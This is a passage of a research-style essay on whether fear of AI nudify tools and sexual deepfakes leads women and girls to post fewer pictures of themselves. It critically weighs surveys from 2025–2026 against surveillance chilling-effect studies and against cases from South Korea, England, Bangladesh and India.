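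Nobody has shown that the effect lasted. Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* says the dip in Google searches was short-lived and that searches returned to their normal pace after a few months. But Marthews and Tucker's estimates for countries outside the United States are larger for the whole of 2013 than for the first five weeks, which suggests that the reaction there was still growing after the initial shock. Penney's data end in August 2014. Page views through 2019 show the terrorism articles gaining readers again at about their old rate, and five other language editions show no comparable fall in 2013. This comparison is rough because the older figures have gaps, but it is evidence against a permanent chilling effect.

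Studies of threats from other people have also produced weak results. In his article about Wikipedia, Penney cites an experiment by Hermstrüwer and Dickert in which the risk of online exposure did not make people behave more conventionally. He also cites Trepte, Dienlin and Reinecke, who found that people changed what they posted after seeing harassing or humiliating messages but did not change how they managed their audiences. This fits poorly with the privacy calculus, which predicts that frightened people will restrict who can see their pictures before they stop posting. However, a fake nude is a more severe threat than a humiliating message and may provoke a stronger reaction.

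In *The impact of online surveillance on behavior*, Marthews and Tucker concede to sceptics that a driver who sees a police car has more reason to react than someone who hears about mass surveillance, because the car is a stronger sign of interest in that particular driver. They still conclude that mass surveillance meaningfully affects searches, Wikipedia use and the expression of controversial opinions. The disclosures probably had a modest deterrent effect on some people, but most of it may have faded.

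### From reading an article to showing one's face

Nudify tools don't create a chilling effect under the usual American legal definition, which Youn (2013), following Schauer, gives as the indirect result of government action. Recent work defines the term more broadly. Helen Norton's *Fear and Free Speech* (2025; abstract on LexBlog) argues that people who fear physical harm from another speaker often speak less or differently, just as people do when they fear government punishment. Penney's book *Chilling Effects* also extends the theory to online abuse and AI-driven repression. These are mainly arguments about how to understand the problem, and they don't measure how many people stop posting.

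Schauer's mechanism only partly applies to photographs. The uncertainty is similar, because a girl doesn't know who might fake a nude of her or whether she would find out. But while the reporter in the earlier example can protect herself by cutting a risky paragraph, a girl can't do the same by holding back a few risky pictures, because a nudify tool can work from almost any clear picture of her. Her choice is closer to posting pictures of herself or posting none, at least where strangers or classmates can see them.

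The conformity theory arguably suits photo sharing better than reading Wikipedia. People usually read encyclopedia articles alone, so they can't see whether others have stopped. But friends notice when somebody's pictures disappear or her account becomes private. One person's caution can therefore change what others think is normal, so withdrawal could spread to people who aren't afraid. The same process can also keep people posting if everyone they know still does.

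A 10% fall in searches is no basis for predicting a 10% fall in selfies, because the two cases differ in ways that push in opposite directions. Most readers lose almost nothing by skipping an article about dirty bombs, so a faint worry may be enough to put them off. People usually lose more by giving up pictures of themselves, so it will take a stronger fear to stop them posting. On the other hand, few Wikipedia readers could name anyone who had suffered for reading an article, while a pupil may know a girl whose classmates faked a nude of her.

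Old photographs make the comparison even harder. A reader can avoid creating a new record by not opening an article, but someone who stops posting still has all her earlier pictures online, so fear may also lead her to delete old albums. The effects of deletion could last longer than the fear, because few people are likely to upload a deleted album again, while a reader whose worry fades can return to Wikipedia the next day.

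Penney's research design could still be useful, but it would require a date when many people suddenly learned of the threat and a comparison group that is similar except that it lacks the fear. Nudify tools spread gradually after 2019, so most years have no such date. Better candidates are the wave of images that users made with Grok in December 2025 and the day when pupils at one school learn of a case. Researchers could compare women's pictures of themselves with their pictures of food or landscapes, or with men's pictures of themselves. They would also need to count pictures shared with close friends, or they would mistake a move to private accounts for a fall in sharing. Penney had the same problem, because he couldn't tell whether people who avoided a Wikipedia article had read about the subject elsewhere.

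The biggest difference is the role of the state, which is the threat in the surveillance studies but may be able to offer protection in cases of image abuse. Critics often warn that laws against online harassment will make people speak less, and a third of the respondents in Penney's survey said that such a law would make them less likely to share their own content. Women were less likely than men to say so (gamma = −0.14). Penney suggests that the prospect of deterring harassers may have made women more willing to share, but the result could also mean only that the law discouraged men more. Researchers could test these explanations by asking women whether they would post more under a law against synthetic intimate images.

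## Surveys: how many people say they share less

The simplest way to learn whether people show less of themselves online is to ask them. Surveys measure stated change, which is the change in behaviour that people report. Observed change is the change visible in records of what they did, such as the number of pictures on their accounts. The two can differ if, for example, a woman sincerely says that she posts less than she used to, but her account shows the same two pictures a month as in 2023. Surveys can also collect people's reasons, which records rarely contain. Two surveys published in 2026 did this, one with German women and one with American teenagers.

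### German women

The German Women's Council (Deutscher Frauenrat), a federation of women's associations, commissioned a survey of 1,380 women aged 18 to 74 and announced the results on September 28, 2026. Its *Digitale Gewalt lässt Frauen online verstummen* ("Digital violence silences women online") reports that two thirds of the women change their behaviour on the internet because they worry about digital violence. They share fewer images, give up online activities and withdraw from digital spaces. The research firm Bilendi questioned the women online in April and May, according to Knauth's *Digitale Gewalt* (2026), which also gives figures for smaller groups.

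| Group | Say they change their behaviour out of worry |
|---|---|
| All women aged 18 to 74 | 67% |
| Women aged 18 to 39 | 76% |
| Women who have experienced digital violence | 73% |
| Women who have not | 57% |

Women under 40 probably made up between a third and two fifths of the sample. If so, about 62% of the women aged 40 to 74 also said they had changed their behaviour, which is surprisingly close to the figure for younger women. A woman of 70 presumably has much less reason than a woman of 20 to expect that someone she knows will fake a nude of her, so many of the older women were probably thinking of something else.

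The last two rows can average 67% only if roughly six in ten of the women counted as having experienced digital violence. Bitkom, the trade association of Germany's digital industry, found a much lower figure at about the same time. In its *Ein Viertel der Deutschen hat digitale Gewalt erlebt* (2026), 25% of 1,004 people aged 16 and over said they had experienced it. Bitkom also asked men, but even if no man had said yes, only about half of the women would have been affected. The council must have used a broader definition or given its respondents more examples. The council's definition of digital sexualised violence ranges from unwanted sexual messages to blackmail and rape threats.

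The council concludes that fear of digital violence affects women before anyone attacks them. The 57% figure supports this, because these women had not experienced digital violence and still said they held back. The 16-point gap between them and women who had experienced it is harder to interpret, because the four figures don't separate the effect of being attacked from the effect of being young. Younger women may be both more likely to face abuse and more likely to restrict themselves, and women who spend more time online have more opportunities for either.

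### American teenagers

Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026) is narrower and therefore more useful for judging the effect of nudify tools. The American non-profit, which studies children's use of media, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,314 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in the fall of 2025 and published the results the following July. In a question about AI-generated sexual content, it asked them how worried they were about "being depicted in deepfakes without your consent". A third were not worried at all, and the other 67% were somewhat, pretty or extremely worried.

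Both surveys happen to have a headline figure of 67%, but the German figure measures behaviour and the American one measures worry. Far fewer of the American teenagers said they had done anything about fakes. Common Sense Media gives the shares who acted only for teenagers who were worried, so the right-hand column below multiplies them by 0.67 to estimate the shares of all teenagers. This assumes that teenagers who weren't worried about fakes didn't change anything because of them.

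| What they said they had done | Share of worried teenagers | Share of all teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| Become more careful about what they post | 38% | 25% |
| Made their accounts private | 30% | 20% |
| Posted pictures and videos of themselves less often | 23% | 15% |
| Deleted accounts entirely | 9% | 6% |

Fowler's article for Common Sense Media, *Teens told us they're not just seeing AI nudes — they're making them*, mentions worried teenagers and then says that nearly one in ten has deleted an account. That figure refers to the worried teenagers, but a hurried reader will apply it to all American teenagers, for whom the survey suggests about one in seventeen.

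The third row is the closest these surveys come to a direct answer. About 15% of American teenagers said in late 2025 that they were posting fewer pictures of themselves and were worried about fakes. Sampling error alone would move this figure by only two or three points.

Fowler reports that girls are more worried than boys. The table combines girls and boys, but its figures still limit how common the change can be among girls. Fifteen per cent of the sample is about 200 teenagers, and the sample included 589 girls. Even if all 200 were girls, only about a third of girls would have cut back. If girls were twice as likely as boys to cut back, which is more realistic, the figures would be about 22% of girls and 11% of boys. Most girls, then, did not report posting fewer pictures of themselves for this reason.

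The order of the rows fits the privacy calculus, which predicts that people will limit who can see their pictures before they give up posting. More teenagers made their accounts private than posted less, and very few left. But people may choose to go private because it is easy, without weighing the benefits and risks of sharing. Changing the setting takes a few taps and only has to be done once, while posting less requires repeated restraint.

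The reported worry covers a wide range. The published answers have no option between "not worried at all" and "somewhat", so a girl who had thought about fakes once, for a minute, could be counted as somewhat worried. It would be useful to know whether the extremely worried teenagers were the ones who deleted their accounts. If even they mostly carried on as before, the resignation described in privacy research would explain their behavior better than a lack of fear.

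### Surveys of fear and harm

Several other surveys from 2026 measured how many people fear abuse or have suffered it. They help estimate how many people might share less, but not how many already do.

Between mid-March and late April, Bitkom asked 1,006 people in Germany aged 16 and over about nudify tools. Respondents heard or read that AI applications can turn ordinary photos into sexualised versions, then said whether various statements applied. According to Bitkom's *KI-Entkleidungs-Apps* (2026), 43% fear that someone could manipulate pictures of them in this way, and 66% fear it for their children or others close to them. The survey also found that 24% think the fuss about such applications is exaggerated.

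People readily agree with statements that are put to them, so these answers shouldn't carry too much weight. In the same survey, 84% wanted a worldwide ban on these applications and 24% thought the fuss was exaggerated, so at least 8% must have held both views. The two views don't quite contradict each other, because someone can dislike both the tools and the newspaper coverage, but the overlap suggests that some of the opinions are not very firm.

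The gap between 43% and 66% may matter more for what people post. If parents fear for their children more than for themselves, they may stop posting pictures of their children but keep posting pictures of themselves. A survey with questions only about pictures of the respondent would miss that change.

eco, the association of Germany's internet industry, asked about likelihood instead of fear. Its pollster, YouGov, questioned 2,012 adults between July 31 and August 2. In eco's *Deepfakes* (2026), 28% thought it likely that somebody would create damaging or abusive AI content about them, while 55% thought it likely that AI manipulation would deceive them within the next five years. The 28% includes people who expect a faked voice message or a forged political statement, so the share who expect a fake nude must be lower, perhaps much lower.

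Although 43% fear something, only 28% expect something broader. Some of the difference must come from the wording and the months between the two surveys. The privacy calculus also offers a simple explanation. Fear depends on severity as well as probability, so a primary school teacher can think a fake unlikely and still dread it, but eco asked only about probability.

In Britain, the domestic abuse charity Refuge and the campaign coalition End Violence Against Women (EVAW) commissioned a nationally representative survey of 2,000 women aged 16 and over. Tech Times UK's *'I Felt Violated and Unsafe'* (2026) reports that 18% had experienced some form of image-based sexual abuse, rising to 31% among young women. Of those aged 16 to 24, 47% had experienced some form of online violence, and 9% had had personal details such as a phone number or address published without their consent. *Is the online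 world getting safer for girls?* (Lai, 2026), written for the British non-profit Internet Matters, is similarly broad, covering online harm to women and girls and how misogyny and online services contribute to it.

| Survey | Respondents | Fieldwork | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deutscher Frauenrat | 1,380 women aged 18–74, Germany | April–May 2026 | Changing online behaviour out of worry about digital violence | 67%; 76% of those aged 18–39 |
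| Common Sense Media | 1,314 teenagers aged 13–17, United States | Fall 2025 | Posting fewer pictures of oneself, among those worried about sexual deepfakes | 23% of the worried, about 15% of all |
| Bitkom | 1,006 people aged 16+, Germany | March–April 2026 | Fear that someone will sexualise one's pictures with AI | 43% |
| eco | 2,012 adults, Germany | July 31–August 2, 2026 | Thinking it likely that someone will make damaging or abusive AI content about oneself | 28% |
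| Refuge and EVAW, in Tech Times UK | 2,000 women aged 16+, United Kingdom | Reported September 2026 | Having experienced image-based sexual abuse | 18%; 31% of young women |

The figures in the last column vary widely, mostly because they measure different things. Only the gap between the first two rows is hard to explain, since both are presented as describing what people do.

### One behaviour or several?

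The German 67% almost certainly combines several behaviours, and most naturally means the share of women who had done at least one of them. The council gives a single share for sharing fewer images, dropping activities and withdrawing from digital spaces. *Digitale sexualisierte Gewalt* (Sittenauer, 2026), an article for the newspaper taz, describes the same 67% as women who share fewer images and less personal information. Read literally, both accounts would mean that every one of these women had done everything on the list. Two thirds of German women would then have withdrawn from digital spaces, which is implausible because the women were answering an online survey.

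If so, the figure says little about photographs. Suppose that a, b and c are the shares of women who share fewer images, give up activities and withdraw from digital spaces, and that 67% did at least one of the three. Then

largest of (a, b, c) ≤ 67% ≤ a + b + c

The share for photographs is therefore at most 67%. It could be close to zero, because the other two actions could account for nearly all of the 67%. We can conclude only that at least one of the three shares is above 22%, and it may not be the one for photographs.

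The American figures show how much difference this can make. The percentages of worried teenagers who took each of the four actions in the table add up to 100%. If no teenager took more than one action, every worried teenager did something. If everyone who went private, posted less or deleted an account also became more careful, only 38% of worried teenagers did anything. The share of all teenagers who took at least one action is therefore between 25% and 67%. Common Sense Media could conceivably have reported that two thirds of teenagers were changing their behaviour, from the same answers that put the share posting fewer pictures at 15%.

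German women may therefore behave much more like American teenagers than the headlines suggest, or they may really be several times as cautious. Only separate percentages for each action would settle this. Without them, quoting the 67% as the proportion of women who post fewer pictures is a guess.

### From people to pictures

These surveys also count how many people share less, not how much less they share, so a large percentage can go with a small change in what people see, and vice versa. A person who left out one beach photo counts as much as a person who took down ten years of albums. If the 15% of American teenagers who cut back were average posters and halved their output, the total number of pictures teenagers post would fall by about 8%. If each posted a tenth less, it would fall by 1.5%, and nobody looking at a feed would notice. If two thirds of a population posted a tenth less,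 the fall would be about 7%, slightly smaller than if 15% posted half as much.

"More careful", the most common answer among the teenagers, might not mean sharing fewer pictures. A teenager may just check who else is in the photo, or wear a jumper instead of a bikini, which would do little to stop a nudify tool. She could truthfully say she is more careful without having reduced her exposure much.

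Both surveys asked about what people already do, which is somewhat reassuring because people asked about imagined surveillance seem to exaggerate how much they would change. But people can also misreport their past behavior. To answer accurately, a woman has to remember how often she posted before she started worrying, compare it with how often she posts now, and work out how much of the difference was due to fear. Hardly anyone keeps count, so she is more likely to pick the answer that matches her feelings about the internet.

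Respondents may also want to appear sensible. Supreet Mann, who led the teenage survey, thinks teenagers may have understated how often they make AI sexual content because they are reluctant to admit it to adults. Teenagers may also overstate how careful they are online, because that is what their parents and teachers want to hear.

### Fakes among other kinds of abuse

The 67% in the German survey is nearly useless for estimating what AI has added, because it bundles different kinds of digital violence. A woman who has never heard of a nudify tool could say that she holds back out of worry about digital violence. She may be tired of obscene messages from strangers, or afraid of a former partner who reads everything she posts. Bundling still makes sense for a women's organisation, because women don't experience these things as separate policy problems, and one man may do several of them.

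Survey answers about why people share less can easily mislead. A woman whom Tech Times UK calls Jane has moved more of her life offline, and if a survey asked why, she would rightly cite image abuse. But the pictures of her were real. Hackers had taken them from private messages in her accounts, and somebody posted them with details that identified her. Neither posting fewer holiday photos nor a perfect technical safeguard against nudify tools would have protected her.

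Surveys of women with public roles have the same problem. The Independent's *Online violence and deepfakes push women out of work, survey finds* (2026), about more than 600 women activists and journalists, covers unwanted messages and cyberflashing (sending unsolicited intimate images) as well as deepfakes.

Common Sense Media's survey largely avoids this problem because Common Sense Media asked teenagers about their worries over sexual deepfakes and then reported what the worried ones had done. Even so, a worried teenager may have made her account private for another reason, such as a message from a stranger.

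### Less than when, and less than whom?

"Fewer pictures" implies a comparison with the past, and none of the published figures on behaviour includes one. Repeating the same survey would help a great deal. If 67% of German women said in 2026 that they restrict themselves and 65% had said so in 2019, nudify tools would have changed almost nothing. If the earlier figure had been 30%, something important would have happened. Common Sense Media's key findings can show that the share of teenagers who had seen pornography online barely changed, from 73% to 74%, because the organisation had asked the same question for its 2023 report. The key findings include only one reading for pictures of oneself.

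People may post less for many reasons other than fear. They get jobs, have children, tire of an app, or send pictures to a group chat instead of posting them on a profile. A 35-year-old probably posts less than she did as a student at 22, and if a survey offers fear as the reason, she may accept it.

The timing of the German survey makes the missing comparison a bigger problem. In spring 2026 the television presenter Collien Fernandes made accusations against her ex-husband that became a national story, and eco names the case as an example of sexualised digital violence. Vorkul (2026) notes in *„Frauen sind auch Täterinnen“* that more people sought counselling afterwards. Bilendi questioned respondents in April and May, so they may have reported real but temporary caution. The American fieldwork, by contrast, ended before or around the time of the Grok images in December 2025, so its figures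 may already be too low.

The council also did not ask any men. If 60% of German men also restrict what they do online, for instance because they fear fraud or insults, the 67% figure for women would suggest a general retreat from public posting. If only 20% of men did, gender would be central. According to Vorkul, a study by Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office recorded for the first time in 2026 how various forms of digital violence affect men, and found that they experience it less often than women. Trans and queer respondents experienced it twice as often as others. Bitkom, eco and Common Sense Media all surveyed both sexes, so their data are better suited than the council's to comparing the two.

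### Who paid and who answered

Most of the sponsors have policy goals. The council used its survey to call for stronger laws while the German government was preparing a bill against digital violence. Refuge and EVAW campaign for tougher enforcement against platforms and perpetrators. eco represents internet companies, and in the press release about its poll it also warned that unclear liability rules could lead platforms to remove lawful content. It wrote that "only 28 per cent" expect abusive AI content about themselves, a result that a women's charity might well have described as "more than a quarter".

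An interest of this kind influences which questions get asked and which answers reach the headline, though it doesn't make a percentage wrong. Sometimes the summary no longer matches the question. The council writes that almost a third of women have "had to experience" intimate images being spread without consent. According to Knauth, three in ten women personally know of cases in which this happened to someone. Both statements may well come from the same survey question, but the first leads readers to picture a third of women as victims, while the second would also include women who only know of a victim, such as a colleague's daughter.

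In the council's survey, one in five women aged 18 to 39 said they had been confronted with sexualised deepfakes of themselves. This figure also needs care, because it is much higher than those from two other surveys. Common Sense Media cites a 2025 report by the child-protection group Thorn in which 6% said they had been direct victims of deepfake nudes, and its own results imply that about 5% of teenagers had seen AI sexual content of themselves. The groups differ in age and country, so the German figure could be right, which would mean that sexualised deepfakes have already affected a very large number of young women. But if it is too high, perhaps because some respondents answered carelessly or understood "deepfake" loosely, the same women's answers about their behaviour are also less reliable.

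Surveys can also undercount people who share less, because a company that recruits people online can't easily find those who have left. A woman who closed her accounts last year, changed her email address and avoids signing up for anything is unlikely to be in a survey panel, so the surveys may miss some of the people who have withdrawn most completely. They would also miss a girl who never opened a public account because she feared fakes. She could truthfully answer that she has changed nothing, since she never posted in the first place. As more children grow up knowing about nudify tools, there will be more people like her, and questions about "posting less" will miss more of the effect.

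### Caution as an expectation

Almost two thirds of the women in the German survey also said that women have to behave more cautiously on the internet than men, according to Knauth, and 56% saw themselves as part of a group at particular risk there. This is rare evidence on norms, and it suggests that individual caution may already be turning into a shared rule about how women should behave.

But "have to" is ambiguous in German as well as in English. A woman who says it may mean that ignoring the dangers of the internet would be unwise, as when people say you have to lock your bike, or she may mean that a woman who posts openly is doing something she shouldn't. Only the second meaning is an injunctive norm. The same women's other answers suggest the first, because most of them evidently hold someone other than the victim responsible. Of these women, 80% regarded making and spreading intimate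 depictions without consent as violence, 86% thought that platforms should protect women better, and 91% supported a legal right to fast deletion.

Pressure may come from platforms or the police. Some British women who reported online abuse to them told Refuge and EVAW that they had been told to change their own behaviour. A woman whose pictures are circulating is unlikely to hear this from an officer as neutral advice. To find out whether ordinary people blame women in this position, a survey would have to describe a woman whose colleague has faked a nude of her and ask how much of the blame is hers. It would have to ask this about both a woman with a public account full of holiday photos and a woman with a private account.

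## Interviews and cases: how withdrawal happens

Surveys leave out most of what happens between hearing about a fake and taking down a photograph. Interviews and news reports can fill in part of this, because people describe what frightened them, who advised them and what they did next. A few clear accounts are enough to show that fear of fakes makes some people withdraw, but not how many, because the groups are small and reporters and researchers rarely choose interviewees at random. Even if 10 out of 15 randomly chosen women had hidden their pictures, the share among all women could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 88%.

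### South Korea in 2024

The clearest case of many people withdrawing at once comes from South Korea. In late August 2024, the journalist Ko Narin reported in the Hankyoreh newspaper that people in dozens of Telegram chat groups were turning photos of women they knew into fake pornography. The Star's *Inside the deepfake porn crisis engulfing Korean schools* (2024), a republished BBC report, describes groups for particular high schools and even middle schools. One group for underage pupils at a single school had more than 2,000 members. Another asked members to post more than four photos of a person, with her name, age and the area where she lived. Within days, activists had listed more than 500 schools and universities as targets.

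These lists spread online before anyone had verified them. Many girls and women then hastily removed photos and videos from their accounts, according to ABC News' *In South Korea, deepfake porn wrecks women's lives and deepens gender conflict*. Most of them probably never saw a fake of themselves. A teachers' union counted 517 people who had seen such images or received related threats, but only 29 of them had checked the images themselves, as Asia Business Daily reported in *Jeon-gyo-jo, 517 Victims of 'School Deepfake'* (2024). A pupil who found her school on a list usually could not get into the chatroom to check for images of herself.

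A 27-year-old woman who gave only her surname, Lee, deleted every trace of herself from social media. She told reporters that her routine life should have been the safest place for her but now felt violated, according to The Korea Times' *Korean women scurrying to take down selfies amid deepfake porn crimes* (2024). Kim Haeun, a 17-year-old high school student, removed all her photos from Instagram. She told the Associated Press that she felt awkward talking to male friends and tried to keep her distance from boys she didn't know well. A count of deleted photos would miss this social withdrawal at school.

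Reporters were looking for people who had reacted, so these women's accounts can't be used to estimate how common deletion was. But they are better evidence of cause than most survey answers, because the women acted within weeks of a specific event and gave their reasons at the time instead of reconstructing years of posting from memory.

The accounts suggest how the fear took hold. The places in the news were familiar, the source photographs were ordinary selfies, and the suspects were classmates and friends, all of which make it easier for a girl to imagine herself as the next target. Some of the deletion may also have been imitation, since women were sharing tips on X for avoiding the fakes. Fear and imitation would both have produced a rush of deletions in the same few days, so these reports aren't enough to distinguish them.

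Photographers also took down pictures of other people. According to Asia Business Daily's report on photographers making their Instagram accounts private, many announced that they were deleting posts or closing accounts because they feared that someone would misuse pictures of their models, even though they use these accounts to find clients. One worried photographer could remove dozens of women's pictures from public view, whether or not the women were worried.

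Deleting photos came too late for women who were already targets. On Telegram, Heejin, a university student whose name the BBC changed, received a photograph of herself from her school days several years earlier, followed by a sexual fake made from it. She wondered whether this had happened because she posted pictures, and whether she should have been more careful.

At a rally in Seoul on September 6, 2024, the teacher Ji Hye-bok said that schools had gathered girls together and told them to delete their photos and be careful. Her speech is in Korea YWCA's *텔레그램 딥페이크 성폭력 대응 긴급집회 발언문 모음* (2024), a collection of speeches from the rally. She was passing on what she had heard, so it isn't clear how many schools did this. Still, such an assembly could plausibly turn a private precaution into an injunctive norm, because a girl who left her pictures up afterwards would be ignoring her teachers and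 her classmates would know it.

### Did the Korean withdrawal last?

New reports of victims slowed within weeks. The education ministry had counted 186 affected students by August 27 and 588 by September 6, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Education Reports 617 Victims of 'School Deepfake'* (2024), whose headline figure includes staff. The total reached 799 by September 27 and, according to Asia Business Daily, 814 in October. These figures don't show when the fakes were made, since many students probably reported older images once the subject was in the news. But they suggest the most intense alarm lasted about a month.

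People were still restricting their accounts in November. Asia Business Daily's *Spread of 'Deepfake' Crimes... 'Change Your KakaoTalk Profile First'* describes a woman in her 30s with two children in daycare who had recently limited her Instagram account to friends because she was worried about pictures of her children. She had also started showing different profile pictures to different contacts on KakaoTalk, a messaging app. This was a sensible precaution, because one of the women targeted in a case at Seoul National University told the Associated Press that the fakes of her used photos from KakaoTalk. By November, the police were also advising people to avoid public accounts.

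The November report shows that withdrawal was still spreading more than two months after the first stories, but not whether people like Lee and Kim Haeun had put their pictures back. People probably kept their accounts private for longer than they stopped posting, because an account stays private without further effort.

Official statistics don't settle the matter, because they mostly cover victims, suspects and attitudes. In December 2024 the education ministry published a survey of 2,145 middle and high school students. It found that 89% considered school deepfakes a crime and that girls worried more than boys about becoming victims (*Teenagers Who Answered "Deepfake Is a Crime" Cited 'Joke' as the Cause*, Asia Business Daily). It would have been more useful here to know how many of those girls had deleted photos in August, and how many had since posted new ones.

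South Korean police accused 556 teenagers of deepfake sex crimes in the first eight months of 2025, more than in the whole of 2024, according to Asia News Network's *Deepfake, other digital sex crimes by South Korean teens nearly double*. If women did return to posting, they did so while the fakes continued, because they had become less afraid or had missed it too much.

### A rule that girls already know

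Girls in England described similar precautions, though no national scandal had prompted them. The office of the Children's Commissioner for England, Dame Rachel de Souza, held focus groups with children in their schools for *One day this could happen to me*, published in April 2025. The children said they were frightened by the mere existence of technology that could strip people of their clothes. Girls said they tried to reduce their chance of appearing in a fake by participating less online. "Girls have told me they now actively avoid posting images," de Souza said in a statement quoted in PetaPixel's *UK Children’s Commissioner Calls for Ban on AI ‘Nudification’ Apps* (2025).

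BBC's *Call for ban on AI apps creating naked images of children* reports that the children thought the culprit could be a stranger, a classmate or even a friend. This makes partial withdrawal hard to get right, because a private account keeps out strangers, but a classmate who already follows it can still save the pictures. A girl who finds no fake of herself also cannot be sure that none exists. In a separate focus group run by Internet Matters, a girl aged 15 to 17 said, "There could literally be one out right now and no one could know".

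De Souza's office compares the girls' caution online with rules they already follow offline, such as not walking home alone at night. The report doesn't present the comparison as a quotation from a girl, so it may be the researchers' own. It is still a good one, because few women who avoid walking home alone calculate the risk each evening. They learned the rule young, often from people who love them, and follow it by habit. A rule against posting one's face could work the same way.

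Rules like this also make it easier to blame a victim who broke them. De Souza, the Children's Commissioner, seems to want to prevent this. In her foreword to the report, she urges adults to act against the tools instead of accepting the threat as "one more restriction placed on their freedom".

Focus groups are good at bringing out this kind of reasoning, but they can also exaggerate agreement. A pupil who has just heard two classmates say how careful they are may not want to admit that she posts whatever she likes. In one of the report's most striking quotations, a 17-year-old said, "Maybe young girls will not post what they want to post", but she was guessing about other girls and may or may not have changed anything herself. In the survey of American teenagers, about 15% reported posting less out of worry about fakes, so what a group of girls recognises as sensible may not be what most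 of them do.

### Family, police and the fear that people will believe it

For *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026), Sultana, Saha and colleagues interviewed 15 women aged 18 to 45, including students, professionals, charity workers and homemakers. They sought women of different ages and backgrounds and asked participants to suggest others. Each interview was in Bengali and took 30 to 45 minutes. All the women had some internet access, and people recruited through acquaintances often think alike, so even if they largely agree, other Bangladeshi women may not share their views.

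They mainly feared that a fake would spread fast and that people would readily treat it as evidence. One participant said that when a fake of a girl goes viral, everyone instantly assumes she is "bad", while people shrug it off when it happens to a boy. Another couldn't imagine explaining a fake to her parents, because sex was a taboo subject between them. A woman in this position may be unable to clear her name by telling her parents that the image is fake.

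Sultana and colleagues describe Riya, a 23-year-old university student in Rajshahi who was active in several student organisations. Peers circulated explicit images with her face on them, and the images soon reached her friends and relatives. People pressured her to resign from every organisation, and her mother told her to quit her studies and leave campus. Riya wanted legal help but doubted the police could identify the culprits. She also feared that a complaint would attract the press and provoke retaliation.

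Lee and Kim Haeun took down their own pictures, whereas other people tried to remove Riya from public life altogether. In the privacy calculus, her family's reaction greatly increases the harm of a fake (S). A woman who expects her mother to end her education over a fake has reason to hide her face even if she thinks one is unlikely. She may also hide it from her relatives first, whereas a Korean pupil may worry more about the boys in her class.

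The police could make S smaller by helping victims, but several women expected them to make it larger. One participant said that officers look at a woman who reports a fake video as if it were her fault and sometimes ask why she shared her photos. Accounts from India and Korea are similar. In eShe's *Girija Oak’s AI-morphed photos yet another example of how India’s online spaces* (2025), a survivor of online abuse recalls an officer telling her to block the abusers and, if that failed, to "delete your account and leave". Ah-eun, a Korean student, told the BBC that police had advised a victim at her university not to bother with her case, saying it was "not really a crime" because the photos were fake.

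These officers may have meant to be practical, but if a woman learns that the police won't pursue the man, withdrawal is one of the few things she can still do on her own. UN Women's *When justice fails* adds that a woman who reports a fake has to show it to police officers, lawyers and moderators, and that many survivors choose to block people and withdraw instead. Equality Now (2025), which campaigns for women's legal rights, also found that Indian police often refuse or delay formal complaints. Fear of fakes and distrust of the police are therefore hard to separate as causes of withdrawal, since the same woman might keep her pictures up if she expected an officer to take her side.

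### Wanting a public profile

In India the clearest conflict is between fear and ambition. In November 2025, the Rati Foundation, which runs a helpline for victims of online abuse, and Tattle, which studies harmful online content, published a report based on the helpline's cases. About 10% of the cases involved AI-manipulated images, often used for blackmail or public shaming, according to StopVAW's *India* (2025). NWMI, a network of women in the media, reports that 92% of the women who reported deepfake abuse were ordinary women, not celebrities.

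Both figures describe people who asked for help. Aarambh India's *Meri Trustline* explains that the helpline offers free support and works with platforms to take down images, so it attracts people whose pictures are already circulating. A woman who stopped posting before anything happened has no reason to call. The 10% is also a share of calls, so it would rise if calls about other kinds of abuse fell.

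Women in India described leaving social media, replacing their profile pictures with illustrations, and avoiding being photographed. Using a drawing lets a woman keep her account and contacts and keep expressing her opinions, while removing the photo that a nudify tool needs. Refusing to be photographed is more drastic, but it also prevents pictures that friends and employers might publish.

Gaatha Sarvaiya, a law graduate in Mumbai, is at a stage of her career when people need to know who she is, so she has more to gain from being visible online than someone who posts only for friends. But when she thinks about posting, she worries that "maybe it’s not safe. Maybe people can take our pictures". DESIblitz, which repeats her comments from an interview with the Guardian, says that this fear shapes her presence online. She didn't say that anyone had made a fake of her, and the possibility was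 enough to worry her.

She seems cautious about showing her face online but not about expressing her views. She appears to be the same Sarvaiya who wrote an article on deepfake law urging India to recognise deepfakes as a distinct form of digital violence and to make platforms remove them quickly. Such selective caution resembles the narrow change in Americans' Google searches after the Snowden disclosures. A researcher who measured only how much women write online would find no effect on her.

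Withdrawal after an attack can be far more complete. An Indian engineer spent years running a business around "Babydoll Archi", a sexualised fake persona built from a real woman's likeness. By the time police arrested him in July 2025, pornographic websites had indexed her name. She retreated from public life, according to the Pulitzer Center. A story like hers is also a warning to other women, and may affect many people who never appear in a helpline's records.

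### People who keep posting

Reporters writing about deletion naturally look for women who have deleted something, so women who carried on as before are probably underrepresented in their stories. The few who appear give quite different reasons for carrying on.

One of the Bangladeshi women travels often and posts many photos for her followers. She knows about deepfakes but calls her accounts a digital diary and says, "I cannot stop doing what I love." Her choice is a simple example of the privacy calculus. Nothing suggests that she underestimates the danger, and she might well stop if someone she knew became a target.

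Another participant sounded more resigned. She has her own website, and her photos show up in Google searches even if she locks her social media profile. "Anyone can do anything with that!" she said. A warning about nudify tools might only make her more miserable.

Several speakers at the Seoul rally objected on principle to women having to take their photos down. Kim Yeo-jin, who heads a Korean centre against online sexual violence, asked whom the internet is for if women can only log out and delete their pictures. Kim Chan-seo, who had attended a boys' school, remembered classmates passing around Instagram pictures of female teachers and of girls from other schools to rate their looks, and argued that keeping women from posting would not change how those boys behaved. People who see deletion as giving in may even leave their pictures up because they feel pressured to delete them. However,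 the speakers did not say in their speeches what they had done with their own accounts, and people can be angry about withdrawing and still do it. Ah-eun was furious that she and other students had to censor themselves, but she said they were doing so.

Another speech at the rally came from one of about 20 women whom a student at Hanyang University had targeted in 2018. He had collected photos of women he knew and sent them to a Twitter account that made sexual fakes. The victims publicised the case on a Facebook page and pressed the university to act, and it expelled him. The courts later acquitted him because the law at the time didn't count a computer file as an obscene object. The woman wrote that she could not have escaped her sense of helplessness alone. An activist read the speech for her, so she took part without showing her face.

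## Experiments on what makes people show or hide themselves

When many South Korean women took down their photos in the same few days, nobody could tell how many were frightened and how many were copying their friends. Experiments can separate fear from imitation by changing what people see others doing while the danger stays the same, or by warning people while others behave as before. But these experiments usually involve made-up networks, strangers and low stakes.

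### Seeing other people's faces

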